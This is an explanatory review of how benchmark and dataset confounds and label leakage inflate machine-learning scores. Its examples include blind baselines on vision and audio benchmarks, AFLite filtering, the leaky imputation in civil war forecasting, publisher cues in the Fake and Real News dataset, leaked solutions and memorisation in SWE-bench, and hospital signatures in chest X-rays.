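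Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose measuring this before release. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into k equal parts, or folds, usually five.
2. Train a language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four folds, with no pictures.
3. Have it answer the fifth fold, again without pictures.
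4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out.

Every question then has a bias score from a model that never trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gave to the right option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's number was to the right answer. The benchmark's bias score is the mean over all questions.

Some of that score reflects what the language model had already learned, so they subtract its zero-shot score, which is its score on the same questions before this training. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.25 before this training and 0.70 after it, the bias score is 0.70, and 0.45 of that came from the other test questions.

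The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model. The questions in VSI-Bench are about sizes, distances and layouts in videos of rooms, and those in CV-Bench are about counts and positions in images. Both sets are built from templates. VideoMME covers video more generally, and MMMU questions require knowledge of many academic subjects. MMStar had already been filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the images.

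| Benchmark | Zero-shot, blind | After training on other folds, blind | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The patterns are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench are about 90 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without seeing it.

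MMMU seems to pass, but GPT-4o, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2024, answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. The two findings do not conflict, because they concern different sources of information. VSI-Bench's questions give away information about one another, and a model can pick that up by training on similar questions. In MMMU, other questions help little, but a model that already knows the subject can often work out the answer from the text. Brown and colleagues found that blind scores on MMMU rose with the size of the language model, while those on VSI-Bench stayed flat. (GPT-4o may also have met some MMMU questions in its training data, which neither check would distinguish from knowledge.)

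Varying the objects and balancing the answers could help VSI-Bench but would do little for MMMU, which needs questions that an expert could not answer without the image.

A blind test alone would have missed the problem in VSI-Bench. Before any training on the benchmark, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on its multiple-choice questions, which is close to guessing and almost the same as its score on MMStar. Training on the other folds added 13.6 points, compared with 5.4 on MMStar. A model can also benefit without seeing the test set. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other rooms, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

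The check is fast enough that computing time is no reason to skip it. The full procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, and 14 minutes for MMMU. A simpler version, which uses hand-chosen features instead of a language model, trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

The contrast between benchmarks is more reliable than the exact numbers. CV-Bench's gain varied between about 13 and 18 points when the researchers repeated the procedure, and MMMU's was 5.4 points when they counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. Several questions can be about the same room, so random folds may let the model learn about particular rooms. Keeping each room's questions in one fold reduced VSI-Bench's gain only slightly, to 17.0 points. A low gain does not prove that a benchmark is sound, since a stronger model might learn more, and a text-only model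 cannot detect a confound in the images.

The audit can suffer from label leakage. Some of the hand-chosen features the researchers considered measured how often a question's correct answer occurred elsewhere, which required knowing that answer. They excluded these features and suggest testing others by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and checking that none of its features change.

### From adversarial filtering to pruning a benchmark

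With a score for each question, a dataset designer can delete the ones that a diagnostic model predicts too easily. Repeatedly removing or replacing such examples is called adversarial filtering. The version used for SWAG replaced wrong answers that were too easy to spot, so it needed a large supply of spare wrong answers and a newly trained model in every round.

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version, AFLite, for a dataset of sentences in which the reader must work out what an ambiguous word refers to. It has five steps:

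1. Train a strong language model on a small sample of the data, then discard the sample.
2. Use that model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split the examples at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and having it predict the rest.
4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, if they are above a threshold, and go back to step 3.

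According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), the threshold was 75%, and filtering reduced about 44,000 examples to 12,282.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to other datasets, including SNLI, where it kept 182,000 of the 550,000 training pairs. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% on the original to about 62% on a filtered version. This drop is weak evidence of a confound, because removing the examples that models find easy makes any test harder.

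Their better evidence comes from a controlled comparison of two models, one trained on the filtered pairs and the other on 182,000 pairs chosen at random, so that the amount of data could not explain the difference. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs, on the HANS sentences where word overlap leads to the wrong answer.

| Training data | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
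| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered third of the data gave better results than training on all of it. But on a separate set of sentences that required world knowledge, training on randomly chosen pairs gave a higher score (56.4%) than training on the filtered pairs (53.9%).

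AFLite's classifiers usually see the whole input, so a high score may only mean that an example is easy. Brown and colleagues adapted the method so that the diagnostic sees only the text. A high score then means that a model can answer the question without the picture, which is closer to the fault they want to remove. Their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, deletes a batch of questions with the highest bias scores, reruns the diagnostic on the rest, and repeats until it reaches a set limit.

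Repeating the diagnosis after deleting questions matters because deletion changes which answers are common. Suppose that, of 100 counting questions, 50 have the answer "2" and 30 have the answer "3". If the designer deletes 40 of the questions whose answer is "2", "3" becomes the best guess and is right for half of the remaining 60.

### What pruning cost VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues made the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each type of question instead of this algorithm. For instance, they removed objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The table shows scores for the video model mentioned above, before and after training on 10,000 similar questions.

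| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

The trained model's blind score fell by 12.7 points and its score with video fell by 8.4, so the gap between them widened from 12.4 to 16.7. Deleting 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. The filters therefore removed questions for which the video mattered less than usual.

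The filters also deleted many useful questions. Based on the published scores, the trained model averaged about 64 on the deleted questions with video and about 56 without it, so the video still added nearly nine points. The deletions were also uneven, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore present the new set as a separate test, not a replacement.

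The filters also left some shortcuts in place. Training still raised the blind score on the debiased set by 11.7 points, and the researchers did not rerun their stress test on that set. Of the seven models, only the two that had the highest blind scores showed the gap widening by more than four points, and one other model showed it narrowing slightly.

The automatic method widened the gap less than the handmade filters, which brought it to 16.7. When the automatic method removed 54% of all the questions, the gap was 14.1 if it removed the same share of every question type, and 14.5 and 14.7 in two runs that removed as many of each type as the handmade filters had. All three gaps were wider than after random deletion. A milder variant that removed 19.5% of the questions did no better than random deletion. On MMMU, deleting 100 questions moved another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within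 the range of 1,000 random deletions. This fits the finding that MMMU had few learnable patterns to delete.

The choice of diagnostic also greatly affects which questions are marked for removal. The language-model version and the simpler version together marked 1,132 VSI-Bench questions, but agreed on only 68. A designer would do better to use the scores to decide which questions to inspect, and to rewrite or rebalance those questions where possible.

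### Sound questions answered in silence

The same fault also appears in benchmarks for audio-language models, which take both sound and text. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight such models the questions from three benchmarks without the audio. One question asks for the source of a "moo" sound, which anyone can answer without hearing it. The table shows average scores on multiple-choice questions. The last column, which is not in the study, is calculated after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

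| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

Models keep over 60% of their score without the picture, but this figure overstates how much the text contributes, because random guessing would also earn a good part of that score. The shares corrected for guessing are smaller but still large enough to distort a comparison between models.

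Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into two to five pieces. Among the questions that models answered correctly only with sound, just 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole recording, meaning that no single piece was enough. This figure is probably too low, because a model that guesses among four options for each of five pieces would be right at least once 76% of the time if its guesses were independent.

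Questions written carefully by experts can still be answerable from the text alone. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in music theory wrote 320 four-option questions, answered one another's without seeing the key, and revised them until nobody objected. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, still got 42.7% right without the music, compared with 55.9% with it. The answer to one question was the name of a "very popular type of synthesizer sound", and only one of the options was the name of a popular sound. On the questions rated most difficult, the model scored 50.0% without the music and 50.5% with it, though there were only about 55 of these.

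*PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent such guessing in its 250 questions about piano passages. A model that could not hear the music rated how tempting each wrong answer was, and a musician favored the most tempting ones in the final selection. Models still scored between 41% and 64% without any music. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gained at most six points from hearing the piano, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 63.6% to 80.4%. Gemini reached 89.2% when it received the notes as text instead, so part of its difficulty was in hearing the notes rather than reasoning about them.

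Both teams published the no-music score with their benchmarks, just as VQA reported a no-image score in 2015. Readers can therefore see how much of a result depends on listening, even though the questions can still be guessed.

A mirrored design can prevent a model from beating chance by guessing from the wording. Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, first asked Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight model, to tell a correct description of a recording from one with two instruments' properties swapped. It was right 64.4% of the time without the sound and 68.1% with it, where chance is 50%. They then made two versions of each of 300 pieces by silencing one instrument or the other for the first five seconds. "The guitar enters before the piano" is true of one version and false of the other, so a model that uses only the wording must score 50%. Qwen2-Audio scored 53.7%, which the researchers could not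 distinguish from chance. The edited recordings may have been unfamiliar to the model, which could explain part of the drop.

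## Label leakage in war forecasts, fake news and software tasks

Label leakage can happen when researchers, while preparing the data, include information that reveals the answer, when a text contains signs of its source, or when a software task includes its solution.

### Missing values filled in from the outcome

Some political scientists use facts such as a country's national income, poverty rate and form of government to predict whether it will have a civil war. Their older tool is logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight. Starting in 2016, several papers reported that more complex models did far better, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

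Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked these claims in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, the same four that claimed complex models were superior. All four appeared in leading journals of political science and international relations.

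Three of the four papers measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In 2016, David Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest. But over 95% of the values in their test data were missing, which the paper did not mention. Of the 90 variables, 70 had no values.

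Researchers often fill such gaps by imputation, which estimates a missing value from the values that are present. Here it leaked the answers:

1. Muchlinski and colleagues combined the test cases with the training cases and kept the outcome, war or peace, as one of the columns.
2. An imputation program learned from the training cases which values tend to go with war and which with peace.
3. For each gap in a test case, the program used that case's outcome to choose a value typical of it.
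4. The random forest, which had trained on the same associations, then "predicted" the outcome from the values the program had filled in.

Suppose that agricultural exports are typically 5% of national income in peaceful years and 8% in years when a war begins. If a test case is missing this figure, the filled-in value would be near 5 for a peaceful year and near 8 for a year when a war begins. A model could then predict the outcome from the filled-in value alone.

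An earlier version of the study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), shows something similar in the real data on agricultural exports. In the training data, the recorded values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the filled-in values did not overlap at all. In the test data, the values for peaceful cases were bunched around nearly the same narrow peak as in training. A decision tree can single out such a narrow range, but logistic regression cannot, because its prediction can only rise or only fall as a variable increases. The leak therefore helped the complex models most.

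Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the error. They generated 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace with one variable that was somewhat higher in war, so that the best rule would be right only about 69% of the time. Then they deleted some of the values and filled them in by the faulty method. If 95% of the values are missing, a forecast without the error should be right about 51% of the time, since most cases no longer contain any information. In the simulation, accuracy instead went up as they deleted more values.

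The table shows the results before and after they corrected the errors. Kaufman's paper reported accuracy instead of AUC.

| Study | Complex model, reported | Best logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
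| Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

In Wang's study, the complex model still leads by 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on the rest, logistic regression scored higher, 0.80 to 0.77. The corrected figures for the 2016 study are little evidence of how well anyone can forecast wars, because the test data were still 95% empty. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that correcting the leak does not mean they endorse using such data.

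Colaresi and Mahmood, and later Wang, inherited the error by reusing a training file whose gaps Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled, and dividing it into training and test parts. In their first report on the case, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that results from a dataset reused in this way can look like independent confirmation. Wang's paper was a critique of the 2016 study, but neither it nor a second published critique identified the imputation error, which remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply.

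Kaufman and colleagues introduced a different leak by using every column of an existing dataset except the outcome. Some of those columns were other researchers' records of civil wars, and another gave the estimated length of the war and was blank if no war had begun. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed these columns, no model beat a forecast that each country's situation would be the same as the year before, which was right 97.5% of the time. Kaufman and colleagues had compared their models only with always predicting peace, which was right 86.1% of the time.

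These errors appeared only in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers. Randomly shuffling the outcomes of the test cases before filling the gaps could have exposed the imputation error. A model without leakage can't predict shuffled outcomes better than chance, but the faulty procedure would probably still have scored well, because it would have used the shuffled outcomes to fill in the missing values.

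### Eight types of leakage, and a count of affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They divide it into eight types.

| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separate | No test set | Researchers test the model on its own training data |
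| | Joint processing | They fill gaps or rebalance the classes before splitting the data |
| | Joint selection of variables | They choose variables that predict well in the whole dataset, including the test part |
| | Duplicates | The same record is in both parts |
| Illegitimate variables | Illegitimate variables | A variable stands in for the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs in a forecast of high blood pressure |
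| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from later than its test cases |
| | Dependent samples | The same people or units are in both parts, such as two tissue images from one patient |
| | Sampling bias | The test cases are unrepresentative, as when an autism study leaves out borderline cases |

Many faults of the last type are confounds or biased samples rather than leaks in the narrower sense used here. Leaving out borderline cases, for example, makes a test easier but gives the model no information about the answers. Kapoor and Narayanan count this type as leakage because it also inflates scores.

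Their published study counted 294 papers affected by leakage, across 17 fields. As of its May 2024 update, the list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields. The list draws on 41 papers that reported errors in their own fields, and one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648.

This count covers only known cases, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all research has the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it a lower bound, because most of the reviews looked only at the text of papers, not their code. The numbers for some entries have also gone down. The 2022 version listed all 62 papers in a review of radiology research as affected, whereas the website lists 16.

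### Fake news recognised by its publisher

The "Fake and Real News" dataset is one of the most widely used for training models to detect false stories. It has 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Models trained on it often report accuracy of about 99%. But a model can label every article correctly by recognising the publisher, without checking whether the article is true.

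An independent researcher audited the dataset in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, published in September 2026. The audit reports most results as F1, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

The audit's metadata-only baseline used only each article's subject label. Genuine articles are labeled either "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six other labels. Because no label appears in both classes, the baseline scored a perfect 1.000. Tabulating the labels by class would have revealed this without training a model.

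The agency's name also revealed the label, appearing in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset contained 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of them fake articles, and after a random split 19.4% of the test articles were also in the training data. The table shows how much the performance of a simple logistic regression fell when the audit removed these faults.

| Title and text used | F1 |
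|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.994 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.987 |
| Agency name removed | 0.989 |
| Both removed | 0.981 |

Removing the duplicates lowered the test score by less than a point, so the model would presumably have classified most of those articles correctly without having memorised them. The audit's conclusion from the duplicates, that roughly a fifth of the score came from memorised text, therefore seems too strong.

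The remaining cue was mostly the publishers' style. Words such as "said" and weekday names pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the other outlets. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered the score only to 0.926, so removing individual words would not fix the dataset.

A small-sample baseline tests how few examples a model needs to learn the cue. With 543 training articles, 2% of the usual number, the classifier scored 0.933. With 135, it scored 0.680, not much better than the 0.63 it would get by calling every article fake. The score with 543 articles shows that the cue is easy to learn, but a legitimate cue could be just as easy. The evidence that this one is illegitimate comes from the words themselves and from tests on other material.

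The audit next trained models mainly on American politics and tested them on other topics. It compared a linear classifier with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

| Test | Linear model, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| New topics | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New topics, with the usual share of fakes | 0.943 | 0.689 |

The last row is necessary because only 12% of the articles on new topics were fake, compared with 46% in the random split, and a lower share of fake articles is enough on its own to reduce F1. Suppose a model catches 95% of fake articles and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 46 of 100 articles are fake, its F1 is about 0.95. If only 12 are fake, its F1 drops to about 0.82 because false alarms make up a larger share of the articles it flags, even though it is no worse at telling fake articles from genuine ones.

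Even with the usual share of fakes, DistilBERT did much worse than the linear model, although it had been slightly better on the random split. It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from its training topics, so its developers would have had no warning. Splitting the articles by date would not have helped either. With the same share of fakes, the linear model scored about as well on later articles as on the random split, presumably because publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period.

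These tests still do not separate source from truth, because all the genuine articles on new topics also came from Reuters. The audit therefore tested the models on LIAR, a set of short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, and every model was less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true.

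LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the difference in length may explain part of this failure. A fairer test would use true and false articles from the same publisher. The audit suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles for this purpose.

To check that its own code did not leak, the audit also shuffled all the labels and reran the main analysis. The AUC was 0.497, almost exactly chance. All the experiments with linear models took about 12 minutes on one ordinary processor. The audit is a single-author preprint about one dataset, but the author has released the code, and anyone can confirm the finding about subject labels by counting them.

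### Bug reports that contain the fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a language model can repair software. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that it contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request posted on GitHub. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see.

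A benchmark of this kind can have leaks, faulty tests or both, and they don't all affect the score in the same direction.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| The issue contains the fix | Too high | Yes |
| The model saw the fix during training | Too high | Yes |
| The tests accept wrong patches | Too high | No |
| The tests reject correct patches | Too low | No |

SWE-bench can accept wrong patches because it runs only the test files that programmers changed in the original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that these files are probably relevant to the issue but may not cover everything a new patch could break.

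*SWE-Bench+* (2024), an early independent audit summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), examined the passing patches from SWE-Agent with GPT-4. Solution leakage affected 32.67% of them, and another 31.08% had passed weak tests. Removing the suspicious cases lowered the system's share of tasks solved from 12.47% to 3.97%.

By then, the benchmark had two smaller versions. OpenAI had released one, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, keeping 500 of 1,699 tasks after three experts had reviewed each for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The reviewers had not looked for leaked solutions, and two months later *SWE-Bench+* reported 37 tasks in Verified whose solution was in the issue or the discussion below it. Removing all suspicious patches lowered the same system's score on Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%. Many of those patches were suspicious for reasons other than leakage,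 so the drop does not measure leakage alone.

The count of 37 may also be too high for the standard test, because a model normally receives only the original issue, not the later discussion.

A solution in a bug report is not always a leak. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that it may be right to keep such reports in the test if programmers will use the system on equally explicit ones. They are a problem if the benchmark is presented as measuring how well a system can work out a fix from an ordinary report.

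Smaller hints seem to be common in ordinary reports. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that 31.7% of 199 SWE-bench issues, and 28.6% of 199 comparable issues from outside the benchmark, contain the name or location of a file that the correct patch changes. Using this cue would also work in practice, but the score of a model that uses it does not show how well the model would find the right file unaided.

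### Tests that only a model with prior knowledge could pass

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team rechecked any fault they reported.

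They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. The tests for one task, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three, because the programmers had fixed all three at once.

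The 59.4% comes from tasks OpenAI chose that were difficult for o3, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. Even if the other 362 tasks are sound, a model that solves every sound task and no faulty one will score 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that score.

A model could also pass a faulty test if its training data included the original fix, so a test with an unstated requirement favours models trained on the answer. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the option had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which came out after the code in the task.

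OpenAI then looked for signs of memorisation in GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It had GPT-5 question each model about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini did so for one task when the question gave little more than the task's identification number.

GPT-5 had the correct patches and could have revealed parts of them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples rather than rates, so the results don't show how many points the models gained from this.

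OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. It withdrew its support for Pro in July 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), published in October, flagged 200 of Pro's 731 public tasks for possible faults. It repaired some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642.

The auditors list leaked solutions separately from requirements that the tests check but the instructions never state. Avoiding both faults is hard because adding the missing requirements to the instructions can give away the solution. The auditors found that very long lists of requirements often copied the correct patch.

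### How long the faults lasted

The table compares when each dataset appeared with when someone published its faults.

| Dataset | Released | How it spread | Faults published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war data with gaps filled in | 2016 | Two later papers reused it, in 2017 and 2019 | August 2021 |
| Fake and Real News | February 2018 at the earliest, the date of its newest article | It became one of the most used fake-news datasets | September 2026 |
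| SWE-bench | 2023 | It became the usual test of automated software repair | October 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Developers reported it when releasing new models | October 2024 for leaked solutions, February 2026 for faulty tests and memorisation |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 | October 2026 |

The September date is for the detailed audit of the fake-news data, and others may have noticed some of the faults earlier. Verified stayed in use after leaked solutions were reported, and OpenAI did not decide to stop publishing scores until sixteen months later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

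### What the checklists ask

Kapoor and Narayanan want researchers to look for leakage before publication. Their model info sheet has 21 questions, and the answers have to justify three claims:

- The test data had no influence on training, including any processing or selection of variables.
- Every variable is a legitimate basis for the prediction.
- The test data represent the cases that the scientific claim is about.

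The sheet relies on what researchers know about their data, whereas a hypothesis-only baseline is an experiment. Reviewers can't verify the answers without the code and data, and a researcher who doesn't recognise an error may describe it as correct practice.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every leak. This is weak evidence, because they already knew the errors and had designed the questions around the types of leakage they had found. A stronger test would compare how many errors researchers found with and without the sheets when they did not know whether a study contained an error.

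A broader checklist, REFORMS, followed in August 2023. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post by the checklist's creators in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, lists leakage among the many errors REFORMS should help prevent. The post mentions a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leak.

In *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues first ask researchers which population their claim is about, why they chose it and why they used machine learning. They then ask which dataset the researchers used for training and testing. For the fake-news data, an honest answer to the first question would be "news articles in general", and a description of the dataset would show that every genuine article came from Reuters. A reader could notice the mismatch without running any code.

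Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 for people who build benchmarks like SWE-bench, which test AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. Benchmark builders can use it to check whether a system needs the intended ability to solve a task, and whether the scoring correctly recognises success. A task fails the first check if the issue contains its own fix, and the second if the tests accept wrong patches or reject correct ones.

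Benchmark builders can check both points before release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes one such test, in which a dummy program repeats each task's instructions as its answer. If the program passes any task, either the instructions give away the solution or the scoring is too lax. But builders cannot check at release whether later models will train on the published solutions. To reduce that risk, OpenAI recommends password-protecting benchmark files and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that developers can search for to find the files and remove them from their training data.

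## Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

A chest X-ray contains signs of the hospital that took it. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. Scanners from different manufacturers add different text, and hospitals process and compress images in their own ways. A radiologist ignores all this, but a neural network can use it to recognise the hospital. If one hospital images many more sick patients than another, knowing the hospital helps predict disease.

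In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied whether chest X-rays reveal the hospital they came from, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
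| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's patients were sicker than Indiana's, who were all outpatients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed. A program labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays from the radiologists' written reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

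### A high score from mixing two hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both combined. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
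|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers scored the same images one hospital at a time. AUC is based on pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and the combined AUC is higher because most of its pairs come from different hospitals. Based on the overall pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A rule that ranks images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, gets all of these right and gets the reverse pairs wrong, which make up less than 2%. The other 25% or so come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half right. The rule's AUC should therefore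 be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, so the hospital's name predicted pneumonia in the combined test better than any of the networks did within a single hospital. The check needs only a list of labels and hospitals, yet the researchers added it after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

The score of 0.815 at Indiana is well below 0.931, but it is the highest of the three networks' scores there. Pooling the data made the network look much better than it was, but there is no sign that it made the network worse. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

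### Where the signs of the hospital are

The researchers trained another network to name the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. They then divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares and calculated how strongly the network's information about each square pointed to NIH. On average, about 36 of the squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners and the metal tokens had a particularly strong influence, but covering the tokens would probably not have hidden the hospital. (The network's information about a square also draws on the pixels around it, so the signs may be less widespread than this count suggests.)

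Using data from one hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images.

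### Changing only the rate of disease

To test whether unequal disease rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues built five datasets from the same two hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of the total had pneumonia. Only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied. The third column below gives the AUC of a rule that uses only the hospital to predict pneumonia, which was calculated from the rates and is not from the study.

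| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

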